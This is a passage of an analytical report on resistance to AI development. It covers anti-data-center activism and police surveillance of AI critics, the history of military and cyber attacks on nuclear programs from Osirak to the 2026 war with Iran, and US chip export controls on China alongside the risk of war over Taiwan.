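But analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expected tighter regulation more than broad bans, and thought projects might move to other states. A Texas moratorium would hurt more than most, since the state accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due by 2030, but companies could still train the next model elsewhere. Investors do not seem to think voters have stopped AI. According to ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion within weeks of the election in the largest share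 offering on record, and the market valued it at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

Demands about advanced AI itself have been much less successful. No national government has agreed to the permanent ban on superintelligence that Stop AI wants, and President Trump wants the United States to be the AI capital of the world. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed more limited controls, ASPI reports. State officials could intervene in a company's work if they judged its models at risk of going rogue, independent safety monitors would work inside the companies, and the state would pursue "emergency brakes" to shut down dangerous models. The proposal is a roadmap for legislation and is not yet binding. Even if California enacted all of it, companies could keep building more powerful AI as long as the officials were satisfied.

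People who fear extinction can vote, sue, march and lobby, but they need a majority in a national legislature and probably agreement with other governments. The neighbors of a proposed data center need only a majority on a council. If people turn to violence when lawful routes are blocked, we should therefore expect it from those who fear extinction. The two April attacks are too few to test this. The document found on the man accused of firebombing Altman's home fits the theory, but the Indianapolis shooting followed a single lost rezoning fight while other towns were winning such fights every month, so lawful wins elsewhere might not prevent another attack.

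### How the authorities watch opponents

American police have reasons to pay attention. Local officials have received threats, and Abrams mentions that the FBI says it disrupted a plot to attack a martial arts event outside the White House with explosive drones. One affidavit alleges that a suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose grievances included data centers' water use. This link to AI is weak, but investigators can't ignore it.

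Some of the surveillance began earlier and was based on much less evidence. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a December 2025 bulletin from a Philadelphia fusion center, one of about 80 offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The center warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centers in the region, although it admitted to "a lack of specific information" about any such plans. Its evidence included an anonymous person's wish to burn down data centers, a Facebook meme, and references to the fictional revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. The bulletin also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning constitutionally protected speech and protest, as an indicator of risk. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, objected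 that the bulletin associated legitimate and popular concerns with terrorism.

WIRED later obtained more than 1,000 pages of similar reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. In one, quoted in heise online's *Internal documents*, a New York counterterrorism bureau predicts that disruption from AI over the next five years may fuel mass protests that turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". In other reports, agencies argue that data centers need protection because the economy depends on them, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*. A fusion center in Northern Virginia, which has an enormous number of data centers, flagged photography and observation as suspicious.

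A guard who notices someone photographing a substation at night should probably report it, because a saboteur needs to study his target. But journalists and neighbors preparing for a zoning hearing take photographs too. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, calls suspicious activity reports highly unreliable because they often describe vague or innocent behavior and let officers act on their biases. Opposition to data centers is an even worse indicator than photography, and almost useless for identifying dangerous people, because about three-quarters of American voters oppose having one in their community.

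Civil liberties lawyers also worry about the politics behind the reports. A presidential memorandum directs the Justice Department's attention to people with "anti-American", "anti-Christian" or "anti-capitalism" beliefs, and the administration that issued it strongly supports the AI industry.

Police have also intervened at public meetings. Boguslaw's *Kein Wunder*, a German repost of the WIRED article, includes an editor's note that quotes WIRED on six states where officers removed or arrested speakers critical of data centers. In one case, they acted before the person had spoken. Some of the others may have been disrupting the meeting, which officers are entitled to stop. But a public meeting is the easiest lawful way for someone without money or contacts to object, and an arrest there takes away that option in front of the whole audience.

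Evidence that AI companies themselves monitor activists is weaker. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. The designation, which is still only a proposal, would help companies and federal police share information about citizens, and sources told Boguslaw that its main effect would be more surveillance of critics. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports it on the grounds that nearly every other critical sector now depends on AI. Data Center Watch already reads activists' social media and sells its in-depth reports, but it uses public posts, and a newspaper could do the same.

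Trump has dismissed opposition to data centers as a "China PR thing". Experts consulted by the fact-checking site PolitiFact called this exaggerated, according to Data Center Watch's September briefing. A foreign campaign is a poor explanation for a 49-point average margin in towns where residents see their own electricity bills. China may well amplify American complaints online, though, since it would benefit if the United States built fewer data centers.

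### Does repression prevent violence?

Harsh treatment could deter violence by making people fear the consequences, or it could cause a backlash by angering people who had been peaceful. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte compared the two effects in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009). Using data from 1969 to 1992, they estimated how the risk of new attacks changed after each of six prominent British measures against republican militants. Overall, they found more support for backlash than for deterrence. The exception was Operation Motorman, a surge of troops in 1972, after which the risk of attacks fell significantly. The response to the Swing riots also had mixed results.

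In *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (2012), Dugan and Erica Chenoweth classed Israeli actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 as repressive or conciliatory and compared them with the number of terrorist attacks that followed. Repressive actions were either unrelated to later attacks or followed by more of them. Conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer, though this varied between periods. A government may make concessions when it already expects calm, which would make concessions look more effective than they are.

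Political access also seems to help prevent violence. Quan Li's *Does Democracy Promote or Reduce Transnational Terrorist Incidents?* (2005) compared about 119 countries between 1975 and 1997. Countries with more democratic participation had fewer international terrorist attacks, but countries with more checks on their governments had more, and the United States has a lot of both.

These studies all concern violence far worse than anything opponents of AI have done, and repression far harsher than a fusion center bulletin. Northern Irish and Palestinian militants had organizations, weapons and communities that sheltered them. Someone acting alone has none of these, and a concession to the movement may not affect what he does. The studies are therefore weak evidence about the next lone attacker, but better evidence about whether the movement would start to protect such people.

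Dugan and Chenoweth stress the role of militants' constituencies, the people whose support or silence the militants rely on. Here the constituency includes groups like Stop AI, which reported its own co-founder. Activists who think the police already regard them as extremists would be more reluctant to make such reports. Watching for signs that a particular person intends violence, as Abrams recommends, would endanger that cooperation less than collecting memes and monitoring budget meetings.

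## Military attacks on other countries' nuclear programs

A government can send police to shut down a laboratory at home, but stopping one in a hostile country by force takes saboteurs, missiles or aircraft. States have sometimes used all three against nuclear programs. A nuclear bomb, like superintelligence, would give its owner an advantage that rivals could not easily undo, so how states have responded to each other's nuclear programs is the closest guide to whether they would attack each other over AI.

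### How often states have attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official approved it, argued for it in private, or asked another country to help.

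Attacks are rare, especially in peacetime. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) finds that only two of these came in peacetime: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. The 60 years covered by the original study therefore include only one peacetime raid.

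The other attacks were part of larger wars. Between 1942 and 1944, Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs repeatedly attacked the supply of heavy water that Germany got from occupied Norway. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War. American forces struck Iraqi sites again in 1993 and 1998, and Fuhrmann and Kreps evidently treat those strikes as part of an unfinished war. Counting them as peacetime attacks would raise the peacetime total from two to four.

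Governments have considered attacks without carrying them out about as often as they have attacked. Fuhrmann describes about ten pairs of countries in which officials in one wanted to attack the other's program but did not. The true number is probably higher, since abandoned plans can stay secret for decades.

States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly authoritarian, and when their foreign policies conflicted. Fuhrmann and Kreps say an attack typically requires earlier violent conflict, because that history makes a government fear that its rival would use nuclear weapons to settle their old dispute. In 2020, other researchers reran their main analysis with the original data and code and got the same figure for violent conflict, which rules out a calculation error. But with so few attacks, reclassifying one or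 two could still change the result.

Sobek, Foster and Robison found that conflict becomes more likely as a country gets closer to a bomb. A commitment problem would produce this pattern, since a rival that expects to be weaker later has reason to act before the weapon exists.

### Osirak, 1981

France supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored it. Iranian jets attacked the site in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, but did little damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and destroy Israel. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

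Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in revenge, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in joining. Iraq finally fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, but they missed by a long way.

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons program. She explains in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq meant to use Osirak to teach its scientists skills for a more suitable, uninspected reactor it might later acquire, not to make plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Saddam increased the program's staff of scientists and its funding tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

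Israel's raid on Osirak made it harder for Iraq to build a bomb. France refused to help again, and Iraq had to turn to a slower technical route. Hal Brands and David Palkki's *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) cites captured Iraqi records in which Saddam hoped that a bomb would let him fight a long conventional war against Israel, so he might eventually have started a weapons program even without the raid.

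Nobody knows whether the raid on Osirak delayed an Iraqi bomb, or by how long. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped Iraq's secret program, but the United States and its allies fought that war over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. If Saddam had not invaded, Iraq might have built a bomb, and the raid might now be seen as the cause.

### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The photographs showed a nearly finished reactor much like the one North Korea used to make plutonium. American intelligence agreed that it was a reactor but was less sure that Syria had a weapons program, because nobody had found a plant for extracting the plutonium.

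Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote later that the Air Force could have done so, "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause a severe backlash. Israeli jets bombed it on the night of September 5.

Syria did not retaliate. It denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Since neither government wanted to discuss the raid, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was under less pressure to respond than if Israel had boasted about it. Few foreign leaders condemned the attack.

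*The Israel–Iran War*, a paper from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, reports that American officials estimated Syria would need three to six years to build another reactor. Syria never built one, and civil war broke out there in 2011. The paper describes both Iraq's and Syria's programs as never successfully restarted. This is fair for Syria but misleading for Iraq, which spent the decade after the attack on its reactor pursuing a much larger nuclear program.

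### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Stuxnet changed the speed until the machines broke, while replaying normal readings to the operators. The plant was not connected to the internet, so the attackers probably used infected portable drives. Journalists traced the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted it.

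An opposition group had revealed Iran's Natanz enrichment site in 2002, and inspectors visited it regularly. Outsiders know about the damage from Stuxnet only because of the inspectors' records. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

American officials told the New York Times reporter David Sanger that the sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), pointing out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising while Stuxnet was supposedly crippling the plant. The officials had a reason to make their operation sound successful, so her figures deserve more weight, and a delay of a few months is the safer estimate.

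Iran responded with its own cyberattacks. American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with disrupting dozens of American banks. Sanctions may have provoked these attacks as much as Stuxnet did. Between 2010 and 2020, assassins also killed at least five Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. This campaign of sabotage lasted more than a decade without causing a war, but it did not stop the nuclear program.

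### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

By October 2023, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). Until mid-2024, American intelligence judged that Iran was not doing the other work needed for a testable device. Iran was hedging, or keeping the option of a bomb without building one. During the regional fighting that followed Hamas's attack on Israel, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines. The threat, which they hoped would deter an attack, helped cause one.

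In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. That changed in April and October 2024, when the two countries exchanged strikes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) recounts that Israel also weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and destroyed Iranian air defenses. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* argues that the opportunity to attack might have been brief, because Iran would almost certainly have rebuilt those defenses.

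Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. On June 22 the United States bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a research and processing center at Isfahan. Fordow lies deep underground, and only the Americans had bombs that could reach it. They dropped 14 of these 30,000-pound bombs, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

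Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the campaign, killing about 30 people. It also retaliated against the United States by attacking the American air base at Al Udeid in Qatar, but it gave warning first and nobody died there. A ceasefire began on June 24. Iranian officials counted about 1,060 dead, so the fighting just about reached the threshold for a war, even though it lasted only twelve days.

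The Pentagon said the strikes had delayed the program by up to two years, while an early, leaked American intelligence assessment put the delay at less than six months. It is still hard to tell which estimate was right. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, according to an agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran later agreed on a framework for inspections, but declared it void within three months.

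The IAEA has never inspected Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. The strikes "destroyed or badly damaged" the country's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA also cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that most people believed the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

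*The Israeli-U.S. Strikes On Iran* (Kimball, 2025) predicted that the attacks would make an Iranian bomb more likely and weaken the system of treaties and inspections. *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* (Horschig, 2025) replied that the system remained strong, and perhaps stronger than before. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, which gives some support to Horschig's view. But the referral does not establish where Iran's uranium is. Kimball has the better case on that point, because inspectors could measure the stockpile before June 2025 and cannot now.

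### The war of 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. On February 28, 2026, during another round of nuclear talks, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack. FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), a study of the earlier campaign, notes that its contributors had expected the fighting to resume.

The nuclear program was one of several reasons for the war. Iran had just crushed nationwide protests, killing thousands of people. President Trump said on the first day that his aim was regime change. He cited those killings, Iran's support for armed groups, the hostage crisis that began in 1979 and the danger of an Iranian bomb. He had earlier said that the 2025 strikes had obliterated the program, but told Congress in February that Iran had restarted it. The IAEA had found no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, although it could not inspect the bombed sites.

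The choice of targets also suggests wider aims. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones sank much of its navy. The attackers did hit Natanz again, along with what Israel called a secret weapons site, but a campaign meant only to stop enrichment would have looked more like the one in June 2025. Still, the unsettled nuclear dispute had kept the two sides close to war, and the United States later returned to it in its demands.

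Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies across the Gulf, where it hit airports, oil facilities and data centers as well as military bases. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Fuhrmann had listed a closure of the strait among the risks that American officials needed to consider before bombing Iran.

Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400, by the UN's humanitarian office, to 7,650, by the Kurdish human rights group Hengaw. Lebanon's health ministry counts almost 4,400 more dead in Lebanon, where Israel and Hezbollah resumed fighting in March. The US Defense Department put its spending at $48.3 billion by November. The first ceasefire, in April, collapsed in July, and the conflict was continuing in late November. The nuclear dispute accounts for only part of these deaths and spending, but even a small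 part far exceeds the deaths and spending from any earlier attack on a nuclear program.

### Attacks that governments planned and dropped

President John F. Kennedy was deeply worried that China would get the bomb. His officials considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using small nuclear weapons against Chinese sites. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would attack the program himself or accept an American attack, but Khrushchev was not interested.

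In 1964 a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, argued that a Chinese bomb would change less than people feared. China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have every reason to avoid a nuclear war. Bombing might delay the program by a few years, but the Americans could not be sure they had found all the important sites, and an unprovoked attack would do the United States serious political damage. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed in September that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one on October 16.

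Robert Johnson was right that the Americans had limited knowledge. They expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. His calmer view of the danger has also held up so far, since China has never used a nuclear weapon and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the first test.

The Soviet Union came closer to an attack in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet soldiers had killed each other in border clashes. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. The United States gave no encouragement. China already had a few nuclear weapons and a huge army, so an attack risked retaliation and a long war. In September, the Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport, and border talks began the next month.

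The threat may have been a bluff to get China to negotiate. Michael Gerson argued in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that China agreed to talk because it had come to take the nuclear threat seriously. If so, the Soviet Union got its talks without bombing anything, but the threat also led to a frightening autumn and soon pushed China closer to the United States.

Other governments dropped their plans for similar reasons.

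| Date | Plan | What stood in the way | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt to attack Israel's Dimona site | Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force | Israel kept its program |
| 1970s | Soviet Union to attack a South African plant | The United States would not help | South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them |
| 1982–87 | India to attack Pakistan's Kahuta plant, possibly with Israel | Fear of condemnation and of a wider war | In 1988 both countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites |
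| 1994 | United States to attack North Korea's program | The likely cost of a war in Korea, then a deal | The deal later broke down, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an Indian raid on Kahuta and then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks it would quite possibly have led to war. William Perry, the American defense secretary in 1994, later said his government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea. Governments tended to drop the riskiest raids, so the small number of deaths in the raids that took place understates the danger.

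### Why some raids did not lead to war

The clearest difference between the cases is the target's ability to retaliate. Iraq in 1981 was already fighting a neighbor, and Syria in 2007 was much weaker than Israel. North Korea could have shelled Seoul, and China in 1969 might have used its few bombs. Yet *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), an earlier version of Fuhrmann and Kreps's study, rejects the idea that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters attackers. A frightened government will accept heavy losses, as the paper says, but China and North Korea suggest there is a limit.

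Attackers can also misjudge that limit. American leaders may have concluded from Iran's restrained strike on Al Udeid that Iran could do little more, but eight months later it closed the Strait of Hormuz.

Secrecy made it easier for Syria to do nothing and for Iran to respond to Stuxnet without missiles. A leader can ignore an attack that nobody has admitted, at least for a while. A government can hide a cyberattack or a single night raid on a remote building, but not a twelve-day bombing campaign.

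Allies can turn a raid into a regional war or help to contain it. Hezbollah stayed out of the fighting in June 2025, but joined after the attackers killed Khamenei in 2026. Kennedy and the Soviet leaders each sought the other superpower's consent for an attack, and neither attacked without it.

The attackers' aims also mattered. Israel wanted nothing more from Iraq or Syria once it had destroyed their reactors. In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Iran's leader and called on Iranians to overthrow the government, so the government had little to gain from restraint.

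It also helped if one strike could destroy the whole program. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their programs in a single vulnerable place, whereas Iran had spread its sites out and buried some of them. There are already too many large AI data centers for one raid like the one on al-Kibar to destroy them all. Even a single site can be hard to disable. The Allies needed more than a year of attacks to end the supply of heavy water from Norway.

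Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center brief that an attack is most likely to discourage a country that has barely begun its nuclear program, and may speed up one that already has the technology and the experts. Syria fits the first case. Iran is a test of the second, and the result depends partly on 440 kilograms of uranium that no inspector has seen since June 2025.

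## American chip controls on China and the risk over Taiwan

Short of bombing a rival's AI program, a government can refuse to sell it what it needs. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit sales to China of AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are the most serious attempt so far by one state to slow another's progress in AI. Some commentators think they make a war more likely, probably over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

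### What the controls cover

The first rules required a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and officials would normally refuse one. According to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the rules also restricted chipmaking machines and banned Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip plants. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) report that officials wanted to keep China from getting the chips that support its military modernization and surveillance. The rules bind foreign companies too, because they apply to American chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world.

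Chips are the easiest part of AI to restrict because only a few factories can make advanced ones, whereas engineers can change employers and files can cross borders in seconds. In 2022 Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favors military restraint, reported that the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 92% of advanced logic chips, which do the calculating in phones, fighter jets and AI systems. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments acting together can therefore restrict the whole supply, and the United States pressed the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate.

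Controlling a chip after its sale is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip, notice when someone in a third country passes it on, and stop a barred company from renting computing power over the internet. The controls provide no way to do any of this.

### Four years of changing rules

The United States closed some loopholes in October 2023 and expanded the controls in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended licensing to much of the world, but it was never enforced.

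President Trump first loosened the controls and later tightened them. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which remained off-limits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15 and replaced the presumption that export licenses would be refused with case-by-case review. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers have received.

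By May 11, 2026, officials had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and similar chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

Then, on November 16, the Commerce Department announced a much stricter rule on renting. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, had resigned in a scandal connected to a Singapore company under scrutiny for suspected chip smuggling. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to supply any data center in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more computing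 power than about 750 H200s provide. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China but gave no reason. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. On paper, then, a Chinese company can buy an older chip more easily than it could in 2024 but has far more trouble renting the newest ones.

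The new rule affected Chinese companies within days. TSMC and Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers while they applied for licenses, according to ASPI. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI canceled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rules "set everyone back in China" and would delay the training of new models.

### How China has answered

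China's most effective reply has been to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, because it dominates their supply. In late September 2025, the United States extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. On October 9, China announced controls on a wide range of rare earths and battery materials. Some covered foreign-made goods if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value (Mondaq, *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials*, 2025). A Chinese ministry spokesman presented the controls partly as a response to the American rule.

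Both governments soon backed down. China shelved its rare-earth limits as part of a trade truce, and the United States suspended its subsidiary rule until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes an unwritten bargain since then: the United States held off on new technology restrictions, and China kept exporting the minerals. The November rule put that bargain at risk.

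China has also used legal measures. In October 2025 it added 14 foreign entities to its own blacklist, the Unreliable Entity List, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). In August 2026 it tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run on foreign software. *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, presented these steps as a response to American restrictions on goods ranging from cotton to chips.

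The Chinese government wants companies to use Chinese chips even when they could get better American ones. Officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Self-sufficiency in advanced chips is central to China's latest five-year plan, but *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) cites assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet lithography machine of its own before 2030.

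Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centers rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Nvidia chips. Chinese developers also train their models on the output of American models, and their government encourages them to do so.

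China has taken no publicly known military action in response to the controls. It escalated its military threats over Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the first controls, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. After the November 2026 rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. Two days later President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and said they should manage disagreements "to prevent conflicts from escalating", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI.

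The truce could still break down. China's suspension of its rare-earth limits ends on January 10, 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. A breakdown would be a serious trade dispute, but much less serious than a war.

### The comparison with 1941

People who fear a war often compare the controls with the American oil embargo on Japan. The Spectator's *America's chip war with China* calls the chip embargo "every bit as aggressive" as the oil embargo, which it says led directly to Pearl Harbor. The Washington Examiner's *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* supports the controls but draws the same comparison.

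The embargo cut off about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Japan's navy could estimate when its ships would run out of fuel, and each month of waiting made a war harder to win. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview with the historian Nicholas Mulder, calls this pressure "temporal claustrophobia". In December 1941 Japan bombed the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering while Japanese forces seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan was in the position of state A in the two-state example, which attacks because it will be weaker next year.

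The embargo explains when Japan attacked better than it explains why the two countries were in conflict. Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. The United States began restricting exports to Japan in 1938 and cut off oil only after Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in July 1941, according to Chartist's *Rode to war*. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, argued for withdrawing from China and breaking with Nazi Germany, as ThePrint recounts, but Japan's leaders chose to fight a much stronger country rather than give up their conquests. China today, by contrast, is not fighting a war that depends on American chips.

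Chips also differ from oil because they aren't used up. A chip that a Chinese company bought in 2024 still works in 2026, so an embargo slows the growth of China's computing power without shutting down what it already has. China also makes its own chips, though worse ones, while Japan had very little oil. Japan would hardly have held up oil imports to encourage its own oil industry, which is roughly what China has done with the H200s.

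China can also retaliate without force. In 2025 it got an American rule suspended by threatening to withhold rare earths. Japan in 1941 sold nothing the United States needed as badly. But China may lose this leverage. Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months. That is probably too optimistic, but if the United States does stop depending on Chinese minerals, China will have fewer peaceful ways to respond to the next round of controls.

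The chip controls are worse than the oil embargo in one respect, because the United States has never named anything China could do to end them. The United States told Japan what it wanted, above all a withdrawal from China. Pham and Scholten recommend adding clear conditions for lifting the chip controls, which would give China's leaders something to try before resorting to force.

### Taiwan's factories

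China claims Taiwan, which governs itself. In 2022 a prominent Chinese economist said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". TSMC's factories in Taiwan could be a target, as the Dutch oil fields were, but they would soon be useless if captured. They need machines, parts, software and chemicals from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, and ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

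China could still gain an advantage from a war that wrecked the factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop AI much more than China's, because the West depends on Taiwan's chips while China is building its own supply. The controls make this imbalance worse. Before 2022, destroying TSMC's factories would have deprived Chinese AI companies of their best chips too, but now they can't legally buy most of those chips anyway. This undermines the "silicon shield", the idea that Taiwan's chips protect it because everyone would suffer from losing them.

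Copeland's *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) also questions how far trade keeps the peace. As Pham and Scholten explain his theory, trade restrains a country only while its leaders expect the trade to continue. They conclude that each new control gives China another reason to become self-sufficient, and so less reason to avoid a war. They think the United States is also weakening the shield, because it will have less reason to defend Taiwan once it makes enough chips at home.

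This argument is probably right about the direction of the effect, but its size looks small. Advanced logic chips made up only about 2% of the chip market in 2022. China spends as much on imported chips as on imported oil, according to Asia Times, so it would still lose a great deal in a war. Pham and Scholten also overstate the power of the most famous chokepoint, ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Export restrictions already stop ASML from selling them to China, so China could not lose access to them by invading Taiwan. It could lose older machines, spare parts and design software.

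Those losses are minor compared with the other damage a war would do. Defense Priorities cites a 2016 estimate by RAND, an American research organization, that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25% to 35%. A government prepared to accept that would not avoid war just to save some chip factories.

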